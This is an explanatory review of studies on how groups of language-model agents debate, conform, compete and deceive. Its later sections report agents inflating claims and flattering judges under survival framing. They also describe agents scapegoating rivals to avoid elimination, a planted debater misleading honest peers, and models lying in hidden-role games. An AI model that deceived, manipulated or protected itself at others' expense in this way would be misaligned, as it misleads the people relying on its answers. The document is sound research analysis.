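Other evidence that debaters tend to agree comes from the similarity of their final statements. Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, took 362 topics from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Two copies of Llama 3.2 3B debated each topic under a neutral moderator. One played an evidence-driven analyst with truth as its incentive, and the other played a values-focused ethicist with persuasion as its incentive. Neither was instructed to agree.

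Reza converted each debater's final stance into an embedding and calculated the cosine similarity of the two embeddings,

$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. Reza interprets this as an innate tendency to seek consensus.

Opposite positions on a topic can have similar embeddings, as in Ko and Geiping's debates, so an average of 0.88 doesn't mean that the debaters agreed 88% of the time. To interpret the score, we would need to compare it with the similarity between the stances of two models that write about the same topic without talking to each other. The four extra rounds raised the score by only 0.012, about a seventh of the variation between debates.

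Reza also reports that the tendency held on contentious topics. The statistical test behind this claim compared how widely scores varied on contentious and less contentious topics. Two sets of debates can vary equally and still differ in their average level of agreement, so the test supports only a narrower conclusion about how much the scores varied.

A second experiment makes it harder to call the agreement "innate". Two copies of gpt-oss-20B debated 100 topics as contrarians who aimed to persuade. With a neutral moderator, similarity scores varied widely, and many debates ended with low or moderate similarity. With a moderator instructed to build consensus, the scores were clearly higher overall. The debaters and their roles were the same in both conditions, so the moderator is the likely cause. The difference between the contrarians and the first pair is harder to explain, because Reza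 changed both the model and the roles.

### Facts lost on the way to agreement

Agreement on a contested issue can come from combining what each participant knows, or from dropping whatever doesn't fit. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built DelibTrace, a framework to tell the two apart. They used 710 moral dilemmas on which human annotators disagreed, and 1,044 issues from news articles. GPT-5 divided the background of each case into short factual statements and marked those whose omission could change how someone judged the issue. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting stance of yes or no.

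The agents then discussed the case for three rounds. In one arrangement, every agent read all the others' messages, while in the others, messages passed along a chain or a branching tree. After each round, a model listed the facts and the stance in each agent's reply. Group retention is the share of the agents' initial facts that at least one agent still mentions. If the agents start with ten critical facts and mention four of them between them at the end, retention is 40%.

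The table shows retention of critical facts after three rounds in which all agents could read one another. Before the discussion, retention was at least 99.8%.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | News issues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 71.5% |

The largest loss, about 72%, occurred when GPT-4.1 agents connected in a tree or chain discussed the news. Individual agents lost much more than their groups. In the fully connected news discussions, the average GPT-4.1 agent went from retaining 93.5% of its own critical facts to retaining 14.5%.

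Discussion accounts for most of this loss, but some would have happened anyway, because a model that rewrites its position three times may shorten it. As a control, much like the self-reflection control, Wan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 agents write three rounds without interacting. These agents lost 19.2% of the critical news facts, compared with 67.8% in full discussion.

Positions grew more alike at the same time. Wan and colleagues measured this with stance entropy,

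$$H = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\log p(\theta),$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the share of agents with stance $\theta$. With natural logarithms, six agents split three to three have an entropy of 0.69. A split of five to one gives 0.45, and unanimity gives 0. Entropy fell steadily over the rounds, and the final majority often matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly.

Wan and colleagues call this combination the "deliberative illusion", since the agents agree more while giving less evidence in their replies. Agents told to be stubborn kept much more diverse stances but retained about as few facts as before. Convergence is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of this loss of facts. Agents may compress what they read and answer the most recent points, whether or not they are changing their stances.

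Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 retained 59.8% of critical news facts, little better than the average of about 56% when each model was grouped with copies of itself. Groups of three GPT versions retained 35.7%, so comparing the mixed groups only with these would overstate the benefit of mixing models.

A missing fact isn't always a failure, since any useful summary leaves something out. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they asked GPT-5 whether the remaining facts would give a misleading picture of the original case. After the first round, it judged the picture misleading for 31.0% of the moral dilemmas and 33.9% of the news issues. After the third, the figures were 64.5% and 58.4%, even counting every fact that any agent still mentioned. These results are the best evidence that the losses matter, although they depend on one model's judgement of what is misleading.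 Human annotators agreed with GPT-5's labels of critical facts about 77% of the time.

The researchers also tested uncontroversial moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given the full background. After discussion, the group judged 19.2% of them incorrectly. The discussion may not have caused all of these errors, because the researchers had selected cases the model got right, and some errors were likely on any second attempt.

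### Choosing between meaningless options

An agent that changes its position in any of these discussions may be responding to an argument, to its own prior or to the fact that others disagree. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) almost completely removed the first two possibilities in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. Their study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026, but the details here come from the preprint.

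Each agent supported one of two options named with arbitrary letters, such as "k" and "z", and the group began evenly split. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random and showed it which option every other agent supported, with the agents listed under random names. The agent then chose which option to support. It received no arguments, had no memory of earlier steps and couldn't see its own previous choice. The researchers also swapped the two letters at random, which cancelled any slight preference for one of them.

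The prompt didn't tell the agents to agree. It only asked for "the opinion you want to support", although AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about the study, says they were asked to reach a consensus. The prompt did call the other agents "all your friends", which might encourage conformity. The researchers tried other wordings, including some that didn't mention friends, and found little or no change in the most advanced models.

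#### The majority force

Let $m$ be the difference between the numbers supporting the two options, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for unanimity. The probability that an agent picks the first option is approximately

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right],$$

where $\beta$ is the **majority force**. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and the larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably it follows the majority. Physicists use the same equation for a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to align with the average of the rest. It fitted nine of the ten models well. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went slightly against small majorities.

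In a group of 50 agents split 30 to 20, $m = 0.2$. With a majority force of $\beta = 2$, the next agent picks the more popular option with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}[\tanh(0.4)+1]$, or about 69%. This is more than the 60% who already support it, so the majority tends to grow. With a majority force of 0.5, the probability is about 55%, so the majority tends to shrink. The boundary between the two behaviors is at $\beta = 1$, below which the group keeps fluctuating around an even split.

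A stable majority can still leave a few dissenters. To reach unanimity in a reasonable time, a group of $N$ agents needs a majority force of roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$, about 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. For most models, the measured force instead falls as the group grows, so each of these models has a critical group size beyond which unanimity becomes very unlikely.

In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents became unanimous in every simulation, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never did. The estimated critical size was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. Models that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge generally had larger critical sizes.

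These models are now old, and the reason for the limit is in dispute. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the measurements with six models, several of them newer, and argues that large groups fail because agents misread long lists. When GPT-4o was given the totals for each side, its majority force no longer fell as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues had reported no major change in simple counting with longer lists, and attributed the decline to the social setting. If Itkin is right, agents in very large groups are as willing to conform as those in smaller groups but can't tell which side is ahead.

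Itkin's claim that some models have no size limit is based on the threshold for a lasting majority, which is 1, rather than the higher threshold for unanimity. DeepSeek's majority force stayed at about 1.9, which is enough for a lasting majority in a group of any size. It would be enough for unanimity only in groups of up to about 45 agents.

#### Conformity against a model's own preference

The main experiment isolates conformity by giving agents no basis for choosing an option except what other agents chose. It therefore can't show how strong conformity is when agents prefer some options to others. Its agents also had no answer of their own to give up, unlike those in Hao and colleagues' test of strict conformity.

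A follow-up put preferences back in. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of meaningful options and added a bias $h$ to the equation:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right\}.$$

If $h = 0.2$, an agent prefers the first option but is indifferent when 20 of 50 agents support it and 30 oppose it. If more than 30 oppose it, the agent will usually oppose it too.

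Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that began evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" consistently settled on self-identification. When about 45 of the 50 began with biological sex classification, virtually every group settled on that instead. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the agents always returned to renewable energy. For more than 60% of the pairs, the theory predicted that a group of Gemma agents could remain on the side its members disfavoured. Unanimity in such a group is therefore better evidence of where the group started than of what the model prefers.

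Starting positions may matter less when agents exchange written messages. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) found that such agents also typically reached consensus, but their final positions depended mostly on the subject and the model's biases. The two results come from different setups, so they don't establish whether the messages caused the difference.

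#### What the authors say it does not show

De Marzo warned against treating the *Science Advances* study as evidence that AI agents can already collaborate on complex tasks, describing majority-following as "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself" (quoted in Dolan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*). The study doesn't test whether agents can divide up work or reason about one another's intentions. The preprint explains that it uses human-like vocabulary for convenience, without implying that AI has a mind.

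Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that real cooperation would also require agents to pursue a common goal and resist the majority when it is wrong. These agents had no goal, and the majority could not be wrong because the questions had no correct answer. De Marzo expects that adding goals or rewards would make coordination easier. That seems plausible if the agents all gain from agreeing, but the experiment gives no reason to expect it when one agent's gain is another's loss.

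## Debates turned into contests for survival

De Marzo and colleagues' agents had nothing to gain by holding out against the majority. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) puts agents in the opposite situation, where only one can win the debate and the losers supposedly do not survive. It is the closest available test of how competitive instructions affect debaters. The models boasted more and attacked each other more, especially on tasks without a right answer. Ma and colleagues did not measure whether the models also became less willing to change their minds.

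### The rules of the contest

Each debater's prompt gave it a neutral name such as "Agent A", a task and three rules. Under these rules, the discussion was "a zero-sum game" with one winner, whose proposal an evaluator would adopt. Completing the task was the first priority. The losing agent would get no benefits and be "removed from the platform". In every round, the debaters read all the earlier proposals and then wrote new ones at the same time.

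The smaller group consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. The larger one added six models, to make up the top ten on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers, as of August 2025. Both groups worked on three tasks:

- **BrowseComp-Plus** asks difficult factual questions, each with one correct answer.
- **Researchy Questions** asks for a research proposal on an open-ended question.
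- **Persuasion** asks for a short argumentative essay on a social topic. The topic comes with a stance, so the debaters compete to write the best essay rather than defend opposite sides.

For comparison, the four models also held an ordinary debate without the contest. Ma and colleagues don't publish the prompt for that debate, so it may have differed from the contest prompt in other ways too. The contest rules combine a single winner, an evaluator to please and a threat of removal, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most. FORD's prompt, by contrast, invited debaters to revise their answers.

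Ma and colleagues describe a debater's reward as

$$R = \lambda_1 G_{\text{task}} + \lambda_2 G_{\text{comp}},$$

where $G_{\text{task}}$ is success at the task, $G_{\text{comp}}$ is success against rivals, and $\lambda_2$ is 0 in an ordinary debate. This is an interpretation of what the prompt does. The researchers didn't train the models on any such reward, and they never estimated $\lambda_2$.

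### What the scores measure

A language model graded every text from 0 to 4 on four traits:

- **Puffery** is grand, unverifiable praise of one's own proposal. One debater promised software that would make any application ten times faster while adding "military-grade encryption".
- **Incendiary tone** is language meant to provoke fear, anger or urgency. An essay on cultured meat warned that "History won't forget cowardice."
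- **Aggressiveness** is belittling or insulting opponents. One debater called its rivals' privacy plans "surrender documents dressed in reformist rhetoric".
- **Sycophancy** here means excessive flattery of the judge, the other debaters or the audience.

The overall **over-competition score** is in effect the average of the four grades. In the four-model persuasion contest, the grades were 1.80 for puffery, 1.62 for incendiary tone, 1.17 for aggressiveness and 0.13 for sycophancy, so the overall score was 1.18.

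The grader's instructions define aggressiveness broadly enough to include presenting a rival's ideas as "incomplete or inferior", so a debater could get a high grade for aggressiveness by pointing out a real gap in a plan. An essay can also have an incendiary tone without involving rivals. The cultured meat essay, for example, attacks cautious officials, and many human campaigners would write the same way.

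On the search questions, accuracy is the share of responses that contain the correct answer. For the other two tasks, Ma and colleagues measured **factuality**. A model splits each text into separate claims, searches Google for evidence, and rates each claim 1 (true), 0.5 (partially true) or 0 (false). If three of ten claims are true, two partially true and five false, factuality is 0.4. The scale has no rating for a claim that nobody can check, so a boast about software that doesn't exist may both raise the puffery score and lower factuality.

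**Topic shift** is meant to identify debates that drift from their subject. The researchers compared the embedding of each answer with that of the topic and counted a shift if the similarity changed significantly over the rounds. They describe this as a decline in similarity, but the published formula requires only a statistically significant change, so a debate that moved closer to its topic would also count.

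### What changed under the contest rules

The table shows the results for the four models. The third column gives accuracy for the search questions and factuality for the other tasks.

| Task and setup | Over-competition | Accuracy or factuality | Topic shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, ordinary debate | 0.07 | 0.24 | 14.7% |
| Search, contest | 0.19 | 0.20 | 30.0% |
| Search, contest with fair judge | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0% |
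| Research proposals, ordinary debate | 0.25 | 0.28 | 25.4% |
| Research proposals, contest | 1.15 | 0.10 | 17.5% |
| Research proposals, contest with fair judge | 0.55 | 0.21 | 5.4% |
| Persuasion, ordinary debate | 0.27 | 0.50 | 14.7% |
| Persuasion, contest | 1.18 | 0.26 | 80.7% |
| Persuasion, contest with fair judge | 0.71 | 0.36 | 9.1% |

On both writing tasks, the over-competition score more than quadrupled and factuality fell by about half or more. Puffery was highest in the research proposals, where it rose from 0.74 to 2.62, and incendiary language was highest in the persuasive essays.

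The effect on the search questions was much smaller. A score of 0.19 out of 4 means most answers contained little or no competitive language. Ma and colleagues suggest that debaters can converge on a correct answer, which leaves less room for competition. The short length of factual answers may also have contributed, since it limits rhetoric of any kind. Accuracy fell by four percentage points, but without a margin of error it is hard to tell whether the contest caused this.

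Ma and colleagues describe the topic shift as consistent, but it fell from 25.4% to 17.5% in the four-model research debates. The rise to 80.7% in the persuasion contest is harder to dismiss, but some of it may come from debaters responding to each other's essays, which would make their texts less similar to the topic even if the replies were relevant.

With ten models, the over-competition scores were 0.11 for search, 0.89 for research proposals and 0.92 for persuasion, somewhat lower than with four. The ten-model group had no ordinary debate for comparison, so it is unclear how much the contest changed its behaviour.

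### Judges and votes

In the basic contest, the evaluator exists only in the prompt. Ma and colleagues also tried three kinds of feedback after each round.

A **fair judge** scored each proposal and gave one line of advice. For the writing tasks, the scoring criteria were comprehensiveness, detail, feasibility and novelty. With this judge, the over-competition score fell on all three tasks, and factuality partly recovered. The researchers didn't add the judge to an ordinary debate, so it may calm any debate, competitive or not.

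The fair judge lowered accuracy on the search questions from 0.20 to 0.10 with four models and from 0.23 to 0.10 with ten. Ma and colleagues think the judge made the debaters converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that difficult searches need. The judge had no answer key in its prompt and was instructed to score how confident an answer sounded, so it may also have steered debaters towards plausible wrong answers. If it persuaded them to commit to one candidate, that could also have lowered measured accuracy, because a response that lists several candidates counts as correct if one of them is right.

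A biased judge praised one favoured debater regardless of quality. On the persuasion task, this increased sycophancy, especially in Gemini, Grok and Claude. It also reduced aggressiveness and incendiary tone, but slightly increased puffery in o3 and Grok. The same models talked differently when they received different feedback, which suggests that they were adapting to the judge as well as to the contest rules.

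In **peer voting**, the debaters chose the worst proposal in each round and eliminated the debater who wrote it. The tone was milder when debaters were actually eliminated than when they were only threatened with elimination. The four published grades average 0.70 for persuasion and 0.59 for research proposals, compared with 1.18 and 1.15 in the basic contest. Perhaps needing their peers' approval encourages debaters to write better proposals, or at least less abrasive ones.

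The voting statements became more competitive. Between the first and third rounds, the grade for expressing a desire to win rose from 0.05 to 0.80 on persuasion and from 0.09 to 0.97 on research proposals. The grade for scapegoating, which here means voting against a rival to protect oneself, rose from 0.08 to 0.42 on persuasion and from 0.04 to 0.48 on research proposals. But some models had already left by the later rounds. Claude left in the first round of every research debate, while o3 won 52.4% of them and Gemini 46.0%. The higher grades in later rounds may therefore partly reflect how o3 and Gemini vote rather than growing pressure.

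### Differences between models

Puffery was the most common trait in the four-model contest, and Gemini and Grok had the highest grades for it. Claude was the most incendiary. In the ten-model contest, Gemini was the most competitive overall and ChatGPT-4o was the least. GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 were also relatively restrained.

General capability explained little of the difference in competitiveness between models. Gemini ranked first on LMArena and was the most competitive, but GPT-5 ranked second and was among the restrained models. With only ten models, even a fairly strong relationship would be hard to establish. All ten received the same rules, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the differences.

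After each contest, Ma and colleagues gave every model the transcript and a questionnaire. They told each model once that it had won and once that it had lost, regardless of the actual result. According to the questionnaire, the losers would be "killed from the platform forever". Another model then sorted the written answers into fixed categories.

When cast as losers in the four-model version, the models accepted their punishment 98.2–100% of the time. In the ten-model version, which used a more detailed questionnaire, the same four accepted it only 0–8% of the time and nearly always named a participant who deserved it more. A debater with nine rivals may find it easier to name a worse one, and the different questionnaire may also have affected the answers. Either way, a reversal this large makes the answers poor evidence of a stable attitude towards losing.

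Ma and colleagues also report that, after losing, o3 and Grok blamed the rules in 86.0% and 87.7% of cases, while Gemini and Claude blamed themselves in 100% and 98.2%. The paper's general claim that winners tend to take responsibility for competing too hard while losers blame the rules therefore fits o3 and Grok, but not Gemini and Claude.

The researchers combined the ten models' answers into a "post-hoc kindness" score and found that more competitive models tended to score lower. However, the score counts accepting a victory as unkind, along with criticising others. A model loses points for agreeing that it won fairly, even though the questionnaire had just stated that it won.

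### Competing, or writing like a competitor

A model trained on many stories about contests could write like a contestant without tending to pursue victory. The prompt describes an elimination game, where people expect players to boast and attack rivals. Prasad and Nguyen's overconfident debaters could also be imitating contestants without tending to pursue victory.

A model can also report more motivation without performing better. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a prompt about competition raised the motivation that Mistral 7B reported before a task from 81.0 to 86.5, but its performance fell slightly, from 5.11 to 5.04. This result comes from one small model, but it is a reason not to treat a model's statements about wanting to win as evidence that it is trying harder to win.

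The fair judge's effect is ambiguous for a similar reason. A debater trying to win would stop boasting once it learned that the judge rewarded detail and feasibility, while one merely playing a role might stop because the judge's advice gave it something else to write about. The over-competition score would fall in both cases, even if the first debater was still trying just as hard to win.

A more direct test would make winning harm someone else. For example, researchers could tell a debater that it may endorse a rival's better proposal but will be eliminated if it does. The questionnaire comes closest to this, since Claude gave up its supposed victory in 19.3% of the four-model cases. But the debate was already over, and the answers had no consequences.

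The tone scores can support the narrower claim that contest instructions make these models write more boastfully and combatively. The increases on the writing tasks seem too large to be random grading error, and the grader saw only the text, not the instructions behind it. Systematic error is still possible, because Ma and colleagues don't name the grading model or report how its ratings compare with human ones. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* checked its own judge, which rated agreement between debaters. On 50 sampled replies, a second model gave the same rating as the judge 44 times, and a human checker did so 43 times.

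### Hostile words and unchanged answers

Ma and colleagues did not report whether their debaters changed their answers. The contest's higher aggressiveness scores therefore don't show that any debater refused to change its answer, since a debater can belittle a rival and then adopt its idea.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* is more informative, although its debaters were not in a contest. Its "hostile" instruction told models to stress-test each position and not to agree without a substantive reason. Models reported strong agreement with a peer in 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones. They reported strong disagreement in only 9 of 7,797 replies.

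A published exchange shows that a model can follow a hostile instruction and still concede points. Two models, both under hostile instructions, rejected the statement that university matters more for boys than for girls. One still challenged two of the other's reasons, including the claim that university is a fundamental right. The other accepted both corrections and rewrote its argument. Its answer to the question stayed the same because the two had agreed on it from the start.

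In a further experiment, at a chosen point in a debate between different models, one debater was privately told to oppose its partner's central conclusion. The partner received no such instruction, but its replies became much more combative. It reported leaning towards disagreement in 76.0% of cases, compared with 25.7% when the debate continued naturally. Yet it switched to another option only slightly more often, in 7.7% of cases compared with 6.4%.

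More disagreement therefore didn't mean less updating, at least on these opinion questions. The models rarely switched even in natural debates, so the rate had little room to fall, and the comparison can't rule out a modest increase in stubbornness under other conditions. Opposition sometimes weakened a position without overturning it. Qwen3.8-27B's average endorsement of its earlier position was 6.76 out of 7 after neutral filler text and 5.54 after a forced objection. Endorsement barely changed for Inkling, the other open model tested.

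### Survival pressure in later experiments

There seems to be no published replication of the Hunger Game Debate. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) cites it and studies survival pressure in a simulation. Five small models spend energy whenever they generate text and earn it by answering questions correctly. A model that reaches zero shuts down until another donates energy to it. The competitive and cooperative versions differ mainly in whether each model's goal is to maximise its own energy or the group's total.

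In the main experiment, no model donated under the competitive goal. Under the cooperative goal, 29% of Gemma4-E4B's actions were donations, mostly to revive larger models that used energy faster. It stayed active for an average of 23.8 of the 30 rounds, compared with all 30 when it competed. Changing the stated goal was enough to make a model give up resources it needed to stay active.

The competitive models were not very destructive, however. When Hansen and colleagues added a cheap option to sabotage a job so that it would pay nothing, only Qwen3-8B used it, four times across all the runs. This is weak evidence of restraint, because a model didn't need to eliminate others to survive, and sabotage earned nothing by itself. The competitive models more often recommended the same job to several rivals, who would have to split the reward if they succeeded.

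Aggression may not help a model win a contest. In the *MemeEconomy* (2026) tournament, the winners, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Small 4, were also the models whose conduct the researchers classed as safe. Without the zero-sum framing, models may not compete much at all. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that models tended to cooperate in two economic games when the prompt covered several rounds and described a non-zero-sum situation, though the results depended on the prompt and the model.

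## Deceivers, hidden roles and conflicting payoffs

In the Hunger Game Debate, every debater knew that the others were rivals. Other experiments hide one participant's goal from the group, reward participants for betraying a partner, or offer no reward for helping a partner. The table compares these settings with an ordinary debate in which participants try to find an answer.

| Setting | Goal | Who knows what | Payoff for helping another participant |
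|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-seeking debate | A correct answer | Everyone sees the same question and all the answers | None stated |
| Debate with a misleading member | One debater wants a wrong answer to win | Only the misleading debater knows this | None stated |
| Avalon, a hidden-role game | Two teams want opposite results | One team knows who is on which side | Good for the helper only if the other is a teammate |
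| Prisoner's dilemma | Each player's own score | Both know the payoffs and all past moves | Costs the helper points |
| Simulated auction | Each trader's own profit | Traders can message each other privately | Sellers gain together at the buyers' expense |
| Sharing information for tasks | The group's total revenue | Each participant holds different pieces | The helper neither gains nor loses |
| Maze with two half-maps | Reaching the goal together | Each participant sees half the map | Both gain |

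### A debater with a wrong answer to defend

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, gave one of three debaters a wrong answer and told it to convince the others. The two honest debaters answered and revised as usual over three rounds, and a majority vote decided the group's answer. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law.

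This in effect puts a debater with an assigned side into a debate where the others are trying to find the right answer. The judge in a judged debate knows that one of the two sides must be wrong, but the honest debaters here had no such warning.

The table shows the changes from the first round to the last in the vote's accuracy and in the share of honest debaters who gave the misleading debater's answer. Each range covers the four question sets.

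| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in agreement with the misleading debater (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −6.0 to +8.8 | −10.4 to −4.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | −29.6 to −20.0 | +27.5 to +40.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | −25.4 to −12.2 | +32.9 to +42.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −23.2 to −9.2 | +17.7 to +29.9 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 to −8.6 | +9.8 to +23.4 |

Deceivers mostly failed to persuade GPT-4o's honest debaters, who moved away from the wrong answer on every question set. The three debaters in each group seem to have been copies of one model, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o was hard to persuade or just bad at persuading.

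Amayuelas and colleagues also report that a misleading debater lowered group accuracy by 10% to almost 40%. Some of that drop would probably occur without any persuasion. If three independent debaters are each right 80% of the time, replacing one with a debater that always votes for a wrong answer lowers the vote's accuracy from about 90% to 64%, because the other two must then both be right. The table avoids this problem because the wrong vote is present in both the first and last rounds. But it doesn't subtract the accuracy the same models would have lost in an honest debate, and Wynn and Satija found that accuracy can fall without any deceiver.

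The group didn't recover even when debates ran for nine rounds. Adding honest debaters made the vote more accurate, but accuracy still fell from round to round. Warning the models that someone might be trying to mislead them helped some but not others.

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) reached much the same conclusions two years later in *When collaboration fails*. A single misleading agent lowered accuracy by 10–40% and raised consensus on wrong answers by more than 30%. Extra agents, extra rounds and simple warnings were again unreliable defences. The rise in wrong consensus seems more worrying than the loss of accuracy, because anyone who takes agreement as a sign of correctness will be more confident in the wrong answers.

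Some groups let one agent decide instead of voting. Ko, Shin and colleagues found in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* that the deciding agent became less accurate when it faced more adversaries, more capable peers or longer arguments. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues' critic won almost every debate until the researchers limited its word count.

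A debater that yields to good arguments is useful among honest peers, but dishonest peers can exploit it, even though its disposition may be exactly the same in both groups.

### A game of Avalon

In hidden-role games, everyone knows that some players are lying but not which ones. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had copies of GPT-5.1 play 188 games of Avalon, with five to ten players. In the five-player version, three are good and two are evil. The evil players know each other, while ordinary good players know only their own side. Good wins if three of five missions succeed, and each mission goes as follows:

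1. The current leader proposes a team of two or three players.
2. The players discuss the proposal.
3. Everyone votes on it. If a majority rejects it, the next player becomes leader, and the fifth proposal in a row goes through automatically.
4. The team members secretly choose success or failure. Good players must choose success, and a single failure sinks the mission.

Merlin, a player on the good side, knows who is evil but has to hide this, because the evil side can still win at the end by guessing who Merlin is.

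Suppose Ann, an ordinary good player, stays behind with Dev and Eli while Ben and Cora go on a mission, which fails. Before the mission, there were six possible pairs of evil players among the other four. The failure rules out Dev and Eli as the pair. If evil players always sabotage, the other five pairs are equally likely, so Ben is evil with probability 60% and Dev with probability 40%. If Ann had gone in Cora's place and the mission had failed, she would know that Ben was evil.

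An evil player can earn trust for later by letting an early mission succeed. GPT-5.1's evil players did so in 9 of 12 games when Ellawela set the model to medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 games at low effort. The prompt told evil players to "deceive and create confusion while appearing trustworthy", so their lying was expected. But it didn't specify when to sabotage a mission, and their patience seems to come from the extra reasoning, though twelve games is a small sample.

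In some games, players kept notes on one another from earlier games. Players whom others had described as trustworthy, reliable or similar joined teams 46% more often in later games. A good reputation was therefore useful even to a player who had just become evil. Some players noticed this, and one warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap". In games with five to ten players, the evil side won 40 of 60 with these notes and 48 of 60 without them. The notes may have helped the good side a little, but a difference of eight games could easily be chance.

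### Lying and catching liars

Being good at deception doesn't make a model good at detecting it. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) pitted teams of four good players against teams of two evil ones, in a version of the game without special roles such as Merlin. The ReCon method prompts a model, here GPT-4.1, to consider what the other players believe. The table shows how often the good team won in the 20 games each pairing played.

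| Good team | Against ReCon | Against DeepSeek-R1 | Against o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| o4-mini | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| ReCon | 15% | 50% | 25% |
| GRAIL | 45% | 70% | 90% |

ReCon was the hardest evil team for every opponent to beat, but it was a mediocre good team. GRAIL, the researchers' own system, uses a language model to read and write the chat and a separate probability model to track suspicions. GRAIL won 67% of its games on the good side against novice human players.

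The separate model helps because some language models miss simple inferences. In one of the researchers' puzzles, two of five players are evil. Alice and Bob's mission failed, and so did Carol and Dave's. Each pair must contain an evil player, so the fifth player, Eve, has to be good. Two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 couldn't work this out.

Newer models are much better than chance at naming the liars. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 25 five-player games. Claude Opus 5.5 identified both evil players in 18 games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12. Random guessing would succeed in about four. A small model, Qwen3-8B, also identified both in 18 games after training on other games from the same collection, compared with 12 at best without training. With only 25 games, a difference of two or three games between models means little.

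These games were scripted, however. The researchers fixed the outcome of every mission in advance and had models write each player's remarks to fit an assigned tactic, such as deflection or strategic fabrication, so no deceiver was adapting to the detector or trying to win. In 20 games between people, the trained Qwen model that had scored 18 out of 25 named exactly the right evil players only 35% of the time. The untrained model did so 20% or 40% of the time, depending on the prompt.

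It is harder to establish whether models deceive better than people. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared 35 games of Mafia, another hidden-role game, between copies of GPT-4o with 28 games between people. Another model read the transcripts and named two suspects in each. At least one suspect was correct for 52% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 59% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that models deceive more effectively, but the gap is small for samples of this size, and it reversed on the fourth day of play. Messages were also much longer in the GPT-4o games, averaging 110 words compared with 6 in the human games. Players who are all copies of one model may also be hard to tell apart whether or not they lie well.

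The early missions in these games best show why it is hard to infer motives from behaviour. An evil player that supports the team and lets its mission succeed behaves just like a good one, so all five players would look cooperative in a transcript that ended after those missions.

### One game in which models agree, and one in which they don't

Hidden-role games make it hard to separate how competitive a model is from how well it lies. Simpler games with fixed payoffs make it easier to see what a model does when its interests conflict with another player's. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 such games.

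The best-known game with conflicting payoffs is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In Affonso's main example, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, but both players score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The models played ten rounds and knew the number from the start.

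The models behaved much like one another in games of competition and coordination. Their coordination scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85, and their scores on a competitiveness index, based on auctions and similar contests, ranged from 0.28 to 0.38. The games themselves may explain some of this similarity. For example, the coordination group includes matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Sensible players choose at random, so their choices will match about half the time whichever models are playing.

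Cooperation varied far more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The gap between these two models is exaggerated because they faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played one another as well as scripted strategies. The other nine, including Opus, played only scripted strategies, and played each game once against each strategy. The spread is still wide among the sixteen, where Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8% of the time. It looks narrower among the nine, with 48.4% for GPT-5.4, 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 69.0% to 71.5% for the four Claude models.

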